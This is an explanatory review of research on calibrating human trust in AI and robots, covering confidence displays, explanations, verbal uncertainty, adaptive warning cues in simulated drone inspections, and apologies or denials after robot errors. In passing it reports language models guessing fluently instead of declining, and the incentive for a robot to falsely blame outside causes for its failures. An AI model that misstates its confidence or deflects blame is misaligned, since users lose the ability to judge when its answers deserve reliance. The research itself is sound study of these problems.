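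The 2014 paper is a proposal with a worked application, and its abstract mentions no experiment comparing operators with and without the cues. The later *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* comes closer to a test. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that recommended two plans for every mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more when the display showed more about its reasoning. The better performance suggests that they were not just accepting more of the agent's plans, which could otherwise be a concern when trust rises in an agent that is wrong so often.

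### How a cue works, and where it can fail

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe how users judge a system's actual trustworthiness. They adapt psychological models of how people judge each other's personalities, which, like trustworthiness, nobody can observe directly. The judgement can be accurate only if a cue is relevant and available, and the user detects it and gives it the right weight.

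A cue is relevant if it is related to how trustworthy the system is. One way to measure this is to compare how often the cue appears when the system is wrong and when it is right. Suppose the drone passes 300 cracks in a season, 200 in clear weather and 100 in fog. At its usual detection rates, it misses 20 in clear weather and 40 in fog. A fog warning would accompany 40 of the 60 cracks it misses (67%) but only 60 of the 240 it finds (25%), making the warning about 2.7 times as common when the drone misses a crack as when it finds one. If the drone's software has a friendly voice, it accompanies every hit and every miss, so it doesn't help the inspector tell them apart.

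A relevant cue may still be unavailable. The quality of a system's training data can be good evidence of how far to trust the system, but users often have no information about it. If the maker publishes that information behind a faint link, the cue becomes available, but few people will detect it. Time pressure, mood and divided attention also affect detection. An inspector hurrying to finish by noon may not notice a small fog icon in the corner of the screen.

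Even people who notice a cue can give it the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people's judgements depend more on a few personal experiences with a system than on large-scale testing. The inspector might therefore give more weight to two good flights than to a manual that reports thousands. A colleague's recommendation is also a cue, and it may pass on his errors. It may also mislead her if he formed an accurate opinion in sunshine and she acts on it in fog.

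The right weight also depends on the user. Schlicker and colleagues argue that trustworthiness is relative to the user's own standards. A diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert may reasonably demand 95%. In another example, two people both want a system to classify skin cancer with 90% accuracy, but it achieves 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so a single overall figure could mislead both of them.

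*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) focuses on how users process cues. People sometimes examine a cue carefully, which takes ability and motivation. Otherwise they use heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "experts approved it, so it must be good". Many heuristics are sensible, but the paper describes an "explainability heuristic" by which people assume that a system that explains itself is capable, without considering what the explanation says. Novices and people under pressure are more likely to rely on heuristics, so the same cue can help some users and mislead others.

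Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the maker uses it truthfully, it reflects something real about the system's trustworthiness, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated judgements. The last condition is the hardest to meet, but researchers can test it by changing the system's quality and checking whether users' trust changes to match. If they secretly replaced the drone's software with a worse version, the cues on its display should lead inspectors to trust the drone less.

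To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive" cues, which require money, time or effort from the maker. They borrow the idea from evolutionary biology, where a signal can stay reliable if it is too demanding for low-quality animals to produce. An independent audit may work this way, because a poor system should fail it however much the maker spends. But Liao and Sundar also count a user-friendly display of explanations as more expensive than an accuracy figure, and such a display may take just as much work to build for a bad model as for a good one. An expensive cue gives little protection unless it is harder to obtain for a bad system.

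### Displaying the system's confidence

A system's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its own output is correct. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, confidence can change from one case to the next, so it is a natural cue when trust should also vary by case.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether pilots use a decision aid better when they can see how its confidence changes. In a flight simulator, the aid helped pilots respond to ice building up on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continual updates of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates made fewer errors and stalled less often. They could see when the aid was doing badly, which the overall reliability figure didn't show.

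In the same experiment, pilots in both groups tended to reject the aid's advice and do the opposite when its confidence was low. If an aid is choosing between two diagnoses and is 60% confident in one, the other has only a 40% probability, so a pilot with no evidence of her own who switches to it makes an error more likely. Low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence, but if there is no time for that, the aid's advice may still be the best available.

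Other experiments show that people respond to displayed confidence. In one by Desai and colleagues, people working with a robot adjusted their trust when its displayed confidence moved between high, medium and low. Verame and colleagues (2016) found that users of an automated handwriting reader were more likely to accept its output when the interface showed its confidence as "very high" than as "medium" or lower. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people trusted an AI's recommendations more when its confidence was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%.

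However, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing confidence did not make people's final decisions more accurate. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones among cases with the same confidence. A user also needs a more accurate alternative when the system's confidence is low. If the drone is 60% accurate in fog and the inspector is 75% accurate when she studies the photographs herself, she can use a confidence figure to decide when to take over. If she is only 55% accurate, she should still follow the drone, so the figure changes how she feels about its verdict but doesn't make the decision more accurate.

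Average trust is a poor measure of whether a confidence display works. Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) asked people to monitor a robotic squad member using displays of increasing detail. Trust was highest when the display included the robot's motivations and predicted outcomes, and adding its uncertainty about them did not raise trust further. The uncertainty display may still have worked, since it should lower trust on some occasions and raise it on others.

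A permanent display also competes for attention with everything else on the screen. Some systems therefore show a cue only after they detect overtrust, and some planners choose how much to show as part of the robot's task.

### Explaining a decision

A confidence level shows a user how likely an answer is to be right. An explanation can also give her something to check. If the drone's software marks a crack and gives the reason as "a dark line 30 cm long beside the bolt", the inspector can look at the photograph and see that the line is a cable.

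Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) automatically generated explanations from the model a robot used to make its decisions. In an online simulation, the robot scouted for danger and advised its human partner, who decided whether to take precautions. Some participants received only the advice, while others also received explanations that varied in content. The explanations made the robot's decisions easier to understand and improved trust and the team's performance. Because they came from the decision model, they described something that actually affected the advice, unlike explanations written afterwards to make the advice sound reasonable.

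The explanation users like best may not be the one that helps them most. Koo and colleagues (2015) gave drivers in a simulator messages about what an automated driving aid was doing, why, or both. Drivers preferred the messages that gave only the reason, and had the lowest anxiety and highest trust with them. Messages that gave both made drivers more anxious but produced the safest driving. A designer who chose between the messages by drivers' trust ratings would have picked the less safe option.

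Users also need enough knowledge to check an explanation. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues studied explanations that showed which features of a case led to an AI's prediction. These explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard, which is when people most want help.

### Fluent answers from language models

A person's clear, detailed explanation is some evidence that she understands the subject, because people who don't know an answer tend to hesitate or become vague. Language models can write equally fluently whether they are right or wrong, so their fluency is a weak cue to accuracy. But users have years of practice relying on fluency to judge what other people know.

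Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations were longer. Changing the style of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the problem is partly the wording, since the model contained information about likely errors that the original explanations did not convey.

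In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how several features of a model's answer affected reliance in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Inconsistencies can therefore be a useful cue if they are more common in wrong answers. An editing program that removed them without correcting the answer would make it harder for users to judge whether to rely on it.

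*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares explanations with probabilities. In its first study, explanations made students more confident, on average, but not more accurate. The 27 students had to work out the missing shape in visual puzzles. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

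In a second study, Cohen and colleagues split 100 people into five groups of 20. Each person solved ten puzzles. Four of the groups had support from an AI, which was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. The researchers counted an error as caught when a participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. People who saw a language model's explanations caught 13 of 80 errors (16.2%), while those who saw the probability of each possible answer caught 30 of 80 (37.5%).

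The evidence for this apparently large advantage of probabilities is weak. The test across all four AI-supported groups gave p = .055, so differences at least this large would occur about one time in 18 if the form of support made no difference. The two groups also saw answers from different AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the explained answers, and a network built for such puzzles supplied the probabilities, so one model's errors may simply have been easier to catch. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of AI support.

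A third study, with 80 people and logic questions from the American law school admission test, reversed the order. All the AI's answers and probabilities now came from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Support | Agreed with AI when it was right | Caught AI's errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
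| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept more right answers and catch more wrong ones. Only the group that saw these explanations did better than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%. The explanations were in words, like the questions, so people could compare the two step by step. The probabilities were less useful than in the puzzle study, perhaps because the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. The two studies used different tasks, models and explanations, so comparing them cannot show which of these made the difference. But Cohen and colleagues give good reason to doubt that one kind of cue is best everywhere.

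### Putting uncertainty into words

Language models can also express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". For this to work, the phrases must reflect how likely the model is to be right, and the user must understand them the same way.

Words such as "likely" and "unlikely" can mislead readers about how far to trust a model's answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models translate probabilities and uncertainty into words. The models were generally consistent but poorly calibrated, and they described uncertainty less well than likelihood. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank such words much as people do but attach higher probabilities to them. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 30% chance and its reader takes it to mean 20%, the reader will underestimate the risk when the model writes that an error is unlikely, and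 may trust the answer too much. If the model writes that its answer is likely to be correct, and the reader takes "likely" to mean a lower probability than the model does, the reader may trust the answer too little.

Telling people why a system is uncertain may be more useful than giving them a number or an adverb. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes research on automated fact-checking in which people found explanations of a model's uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a numerical score. A fact-checker who knows that two sources disagree can read them both, but if she sees only a score of 60%, she has to guess where the problem is. Ratings of helpfulness are weak evidence, though, as the drivers in the simulator showed.

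### An answer for every question

The clearest cue a language model can give is to decline to answer. When it answers anyway, its answer may also affect whether the user admits she doesn't know.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could leave any question unanswered. Some had access to advice from a language model. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, to separate the effect of receiving an answer from the benefit of receiving a good one. In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer.

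The table shows how often people declined to answer, which includes writing "I don't know" and leaving the answer blank.

| Study | How people got the advice | No money at stake: without AI / with AI | Money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | On request, live | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b (310) | On request, prerecorded | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 (812) | On request, prerecorded | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
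| 3 (843) | On request, prerecorded | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4 (853) | Automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. In the one study that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without. Incentives helped a little in the two studies where people had to request advice and could win or lose money. They asked for advice less often and answered more accurately than when no money was at stake, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI.

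Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants did not know that. Someone whose experience with AI assistants has mostly been good could reasonably expect a better answer from one than from her own vague memory of a film. The experiments do show that people had no clear sign in the answers that they were wrong, since a fluent wrong answer looked much like a fluent right one. They do not show that people trusted the AI, because the researchers did not measure trust, and having an answer available may also make guessing feel easier or less embarrassing. Nobody yet knows whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses as much.

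The more often a model guesses, the less a user can infer from getting an answer, and current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on the firm's AA-Omniscience test. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

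Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest. That makes about 24 wrong answers and 16 refusals, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. The second answers only 4% of the other 40 wrongly, which makes about 2 wrong answers and 38 refusals, so 97% of the answers it gives are right. Its answers therefore deserve far more trust, but a user who switches between the models sees equally confident paragraphs from both and has no obvious way to discover the difference.

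### When a cue informs and when it persuades

Signal detection theory can also distinguish cues that inform users from cues that merely persuade them. A cue that merely persuades lowers users' threshold for accepting answers, so they accept more right answers (hits) and more wrong ones (false alarms). An informative cue increases their sensitivity (d'), which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

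Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared how well people judged an AI's answers when shown different kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which participants were unlikely to be able to solve. Each person saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

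Palod and colleagues report the hit rates below. The false-alarm rates and d' follow from their figures for hits and overall accuracy.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

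Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results don't support so sharp a contrast. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2, and its d' was as high as that of the two-sided arguments. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call false trust, was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%).

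Two-sided arguments were the only format that seemed to noticeably reduce the acceptance of wrong answers, from 53% to 47%. This matters most when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. But each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is around 10 points. No group was good at the task, and the best were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

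A persuasive cue can improve results if people trust a system too little. Suppose a cue makes users accept 10 of every 100 answers they would have rejected, whether or not those answers are right. If 90% of the rejected answers were right, users accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. If half were right, they accept five more of each. A trial with a good system could therefore make the cue look successful, but the cue would persuade people just as effectively if an update later made the system worse.

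## Detecting miscalibrated trust and prompting the user to reconsider

A bridge inspector using a drone may stop noticing a permanent fog warning on her screen after a few weeks. The drone's software could instead monitor her choices and warn her only when she seems to trust the drone too much or too little. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) presents a method of this kind for people who can either leave each task to a machine or do it themselves.

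People need new evidence to change their trust, but they often get it only by changing their behaviour. An inspector who always accepts the drone's marks never finds the cracks it missed, and one who never uses the drone never sees it succeed. Okamura and Yamada address this with a trust calibration cue, a prompt that appears only when the software detects miscalibrated trust. Unlike the cues in De Visser and colleagues' 2014 grid, it need not explain anything about the machine, as long as it makes the user reconsider.

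### Inferring trust from a choice

The method uses three probabilities:

- P_auto is the probability that the machine does a task correctly.
- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto. Okamura and Yamada call this trust, though it is closer to perceived trustworthiness.
- P_man is the probability that the user does the task correctly by hand.

Overtrust would simply mean that P_trust is higher than P_auto, but software cannot observe P_trust. Okamura and Yamada therefore add the user's self-confidence, which is her own estimate of P_man, and redefine the two errors:

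- Overtrust: P_trust > self-confidence, and P_man > P_auto
- Undertrust: P_trust < self-confidence, and P_man < P_auto

The first half of each condition concerns what the user believes, which the software infers from her choice. If, as Lee and Moray proposed, people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, then her decision whether to rely on it shows which is higher, without anyone measuring either. For the second half, the software has to estimate whether the user or the machine is better at the task. Suppose the inspector finds 75% of cracks by hand, while the drone finds 60% in fog and 90% in sunshine. Accepting the drone's marks in fog then counts as overtrust, and climbing to inspect by hand in sunshine counts as undertrust.

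These conditions identify poor choices, which do not always come from misjudging the machine. Suppose the inspector knows that the drone finds 60% of cracks in fog but wrongly believes that she would find only 50%. When she accepts its marks, the software registers overtrust, although her trust in the drone is calibrated and her mistake is underestimating her own ability.

### The detection rule

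In Okamura and Yamada's experiments, the user chooses at each of a series of checkpoints whether to rely on the machine. The software flags each checkpoint where she relies on the machine but would do better herself. It shows a cue if it flags the current checkpoint and has flagged at least one of the previous two. The table shows an example in which the user is right 75% of the time and the machine is right 50% of the time.

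| Checkpoint | User's choice | Flag | Flags at previous two | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine | Yes | – | No |
| 2 | By hand | No | – | No |
| 3 | By hand | No | One | No |
| 4 | Machine | Yes | None | No |
| 5 | Machine | Yes | One | Yes |

The rule does not trigger a cue after the isolated choice at checkpoint 4, but it does when the user repeats that choice. If she had also chosen the machine at checkpoint 3, the cue would have appeared there because checkpoint 1 was already flagged. The same rule with the conditions reversed detects undertrust.

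### Pothole inspections in a thunderstorm

In the first experiment, 194 online participants flew a simulated drone along a road with 30 checkpoints, ten of which had potholes. They aimed to inspect 22 checkpoints in eight and a half minutes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. Participants read that manual inspection had an average success rate of 75% and that the drone was very reliable, though affected by the weather. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability, but participants never learned the correct answers.

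The drone was 90% reliable in fine weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, the screen darkened and reliability fell to 50%. One group received no cues, while the others received a red warning triangle, a tone that fell in pitch, a cartoon drone with an unhappy face, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea."

Okamura and Yamada analysed the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time; the other 78 had strayed too far from the route. The table compares the first six checkpoints with checkpoints 10 to 15. Here sensitivity (d') measures how well the participant and drone together distinguished roads with potholes from those without.

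| Cue | People | By hand, fine weather | By hand, storm | d', fine weather | d', storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 1.36 | 0.38 |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 1.35 | 0.52 |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 1.40 | 0.54 |

Despite the thunder and the indicator, people without cues left 78% of the storm inspections to a drone that did little better than guessing. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand in the storm than in fine weather. However, only the written message led to significantly more inspection by hand, and a significantly higher d', than no cue. The groups were too small to show whether the other three cues work.

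Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written message and 60% without cues, though the five groups did not differ significantly. Inspections by hand in the storm were right more than 85% of the time, so even the group with the message would probably have done better to ignore the drone completely.

Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it mentioned the user's choice, whereas the other cues only signalled that something was wrong. But when there are only two options, criticising one amounts to recommending the other, so participants may have obeyed the message without changing their opinion of the drone. The higher d' cannot rule this out, because people were better than the drone in the storm, and switching would have improved the results whatever the reason for it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that effective interventions depend on users recognising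 when a system is reliable and adapting to it. Researchers could test for this by removing the cues after a while and checking whether people still responded to the next storm.

### When users trust the drone too little

*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested both kinds of error with 70 people. Participants inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight, with the weather changing between blocks. The drone was 88% reliable in fine weather and 50% reliable in storms. To estimate P_man, the researchers had 32 other people inspect everything by hand; they were right 83% of the time in fine weather and 79% in storms. The only cue was the written message, which now appeared after either kind of error. The table shows how often participants inspected by hand.

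| Weather | Cues | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, storm, fine | No (17 people) | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Fine, storm, fine | Yes (18) | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, fine, storm | No (21) | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, fine, storm | Yes (14) | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The top two rows support the earlier result for overtrust. The evidence on undertrust is weaker. When a storm gave way to fine weather, people with cues inspected by hand significantly less, while the group without cues did not change significantly. But the two groups differed by only 10 percentage points then, and the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 11 points in that difference. In the last block, people without cues also adapted to the storm, so the cues may partly have sped up learning that would have happened anyway.

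Undertrust was more common in a third experiment, in which people could steer a drone at any moment (Okamura, 2020, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*). The software checked every 0.12 seconds whether the person or the autopilot was in control. It counted the person as relying on the autopilot if the autopilot had been in control for more than half of the last 12 seconds.

In the first stretch of fine weather, the autopilot's success rate was 93%, compared with 79% for people who always steered by hand. Yet participants without cues steered by hand 67% of the time, and those with cues 51%. In the storm, when the autopilot's success rate fell to 69%, participants with cues increased their steering by hand to 74%. Over the whole flight, they averaged 2.39 metres from the centre of the course, compared with 3.51 metres for participants without cues and 2.72 metres for the autopilot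 alone. With only 32 people in the analysis, the difference between the two groups was just short of significance (p = .06).

Forty percent of participants said they took over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. They seem to have paid more attention to how the drone was flying than to the indicator that showed it was reliable.

### When the software misjudges itself or the user

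In these experiments, the researchers set the drone's reliability and knew exactly when it would drop. A system in real use has to estimate its own reliability. The right cue depends only on whether the user or the machine performs better, so a rough estimate is enough unless the two are close, in which case an error can make the cue steer the user toward the worse one.

Suppose the drone's software estimates that it finds 80% of cracks in fog, when it really finds 60%. The inspector, who finds 75%, is right to climb, but the software classifies her choice as undertrust and warns her that climbing might not be a good idea. This could easily happen in conditions the designers did not foresee, because the software may then miss cracks and also overestimate how many it finds.

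The software also needs an estimate of the user's skill. Okamura and Yamada applied one estimate to everyone, but an expert who finds 85% of cracks and a trainee who finds 50% should respond differently to a drone that finds 60%. If the software uses 75% for both, it will discourage the trainee from relying on a drone that finds more cracks than the trainee does. Okamura and Yamada suggest measuring skill in practice runs, but this takes many trials. With 20 photographs, an estimate of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and with 100 photographs the margin is still 8 or 9 points.

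A user may also have good reasons to rely on a less accurate machine. Okamura and Yamada propose replacing the two success rates with expected utilities, which include the benefits and drawbacks of each option. Suppose a correct inspection earns 10 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and climbing deducts 2 points. In fog, climbing has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 2 = 5.5, and relying on the drone has an expected value of 0.60 × 10 = 6. The inspector should therefore rely on the drone, but the original rule would classify this as overtrust. Using expected utilities requires someone to choose the values, a problem Okamura and Yamada leave to future research.

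*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes an indicator that needs no knowledge of how the AI works. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options, using information about the current situation, and learns from the results. It could learn that the drone does worse in fog, so nobody would have to program this in. But it would need feedback on which decisions were right, and the drone's software has no record of the cracks it missed.

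### Predicting what a cue will do

In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) criticise the original rule for counting mistaken choices without considering which tasks they involved, although a failure affects trust most on similar tasks. They therefore trained a neural network to predict each user's next choice from that user's past interactions with the AI.

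Participants read distorted letters in 60 images and could leave any image to an AI that was right about half the time. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer. The network was trained on data from 151 people and predicted their choices with up to 81.6% accuracy. For each image, it predicts how likely the user is to choose the AI with the cue and without it. The software then shows the cue if doing so would bring that likelihood sufficiently closer to the AI's probability of being right. In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of being right, and the user was predicted to choose it with a likelihood of 66% with the cue and 35% without it, so the software showed the cue.

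Fukuchi and Yamada tested the method on 52 new people and compared them with the earlier participants, who had seen cues at random moments. With random timing, people made worse choices when they saw fewer cues. When predictions determined the timing, the number of cues made little difference, so the software could show fewer. This comparison is better evidence that timing matters than a comparison with no cues would be, although the researchers did not assign people to the two conditions at random.

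The target itself is questionable. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method ignores the user's ability, and their participants were right on 84.4% of the images they read themselves. If an AI is right on 70% of the same kind of image, a user that accurate should read every image herself rather than leave 70% of them to the AI.

Lebiere and colleagues suggest basing adaptive support on their model of memory. If fitted to one person's experience, the model could help software predict when that person's trust will be miscalibrated and decide how much information to show. They have not tested such support with people, but they have used the model to simulate what disturbs trust. Simulated users chose between the automated aid and the human commander from the earlier test after seeing information such as the age of the aid's data.

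When the display showed only the data's age, the simulated users chose the commander 28% of the time. Extra failures that reduced the aid's reliability from 70% to about 63% raised this share to 40% when they occurred throughout the session and to 49% when they all came in the first third. An unusually good start lowered it to 16%, mostly because users relied on the aid in situations where it was normally unreliable. If real people behave like the model, prompts may be most useful early on, before a lucky or unlucky start has shaped their expectations.

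### Asking users how much they trust the system

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) ask participants to rate their trust instead of inferring it from their choices. Participants solved 30 problems with an AI's advice, learned the correct answer after each one and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms, and other participants answered school science questions. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

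When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its next answer, which reduced rejection of correct advice in those cases by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Always showing supporting explanations did not help as much, and it made the doctors' decisions less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, it did not help to show a ten-second message that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning.

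Another test used a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, with two groups of 30 people. When trust was very low or very high and the user and the model initially disagreed, adapting the explanations raised the accuracy of final decisions from 58.4% to 67.8%.

This approach does not require knowing the AI's reliability or the user's skill, but it detects extreme trust rather than miscalibrated trust. Someone who rates their trust in an excellent AI at 9 will still see reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual trustworthiness, which would require knowing its reliability.

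Few people would rate their trust after every decision in real work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from only the AI's and the user's answers. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with reported trust, and no method reliably detected when trust was low or high. Guo and Yang's model was much more accurate in their own experiment, but it received a new trust report every ten trials.

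An assistant may respond wrongly to a person's trust ratings even when the ratings are accurate. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured how their reliance changed. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, the errors reduced reliance less than they reduced trust ratings, and people continued to rely on the AI too much. An assistant that responded to the lower ratings by arguing for its next answer could make this over-reliance worse. Checking people's recent choices as well as their ratings would help avoid this.

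## Repairing and lowering trust after errors

When the inspector finds a crack that her drone missed, her trust in it will probably fall. The drone's software can then apologize, explain the error or promise to do better. It could also have warned her beforehand that a miss was likely. Researchers call actions "trust repair" if they aim to raise trust when it is too low, and "trust dampening" if they aim to lower it when it is too high.

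### What each response should change

The usual responses to an error are meant to affect different parts of the user's judgement. The table gives invented examples for the drone. The intended effects of the first four responses are based on *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) and *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

| Response | Example | Intended effect on the inspector |
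|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I missed that crack." | She forgives the error and sees the drone in a better light |
| Explanation | "Fog blurred the photograph." | She understands why the drone failed |
| Promise | "I'll find the next one." | She expects it to do better in future |
| Denial | "My camera was fine. The map was wrong." | She blames something else |
| Warning | "I may miss cracks in this fog." | She expects less before any error happens |

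Unlike an apology alone, a true explanation gives her information about the next flight, because she can use it to work out when the same error might happen again.

### Apologies and denials in a warehouse

Esterwood and Robert tested three of these responses with 400 people in a simulated warehouse. A robot picked ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number, gaining a point for a correct decision and losing one for a mistake. The robot made no errors for one group of 80. For the other four groups, it picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. It then stayed silent, apologised, denied the error or promised to do better, depending on the group.

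Before the task, participants rated how far they thought the robot could have experiences such as joy or pain. After an apology, the change in trust was 0.44 points more favourable for each extra point on this rating. The figure was 0.32 for denials, 0.15 for silence and −0.01 for promises. Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies and denials work better when people believe the robot can feel, perhaps because the robot then seems sincere. The evidence for denials is weak, because their figure was not significantly higher than that for silence. Believing that the robot could act on intentions made no clear difference to how well any of the responses worked.

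*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites other research in which apologies that accepted blame restored trust better than denials, which were sometimes worse than no response. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which the most effective explanations attributed the failure to outside causes. A maker who wanted only to raise trust would therefore have a reason to blame outside causes even when they played no part in the failure.

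*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) compared silence with two kinds of acknowledgement after a robot's errors. Each of 54 people solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed during three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it. After one failure, the robot did not react. After another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to make any necessary fixes. After the third, it named the fault and apologised, and if it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, it also tried to correct the mistake.

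After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the error, whether vaguely or fully, than if it stayed silent. Neither acknowledgement made a significant difference after a freeze, perhaps because the robot was already moving again and had nothing left to fix. The full response, in which the robot identified the fault and acted on it, did not produce significantly more trust than the vague one. The experiment was small enough to miss a moderate difference, but people may have trusted the robot more simply because it admitted the error. However, in an experiment by Lane and colleagues that the paper summarises, robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did nothing.

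### When the robot keeps failing

Repairs tend to become less effective as errors accumulate. In another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that responded to its mistakes with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After three mistakes, none of the four strategies had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023).

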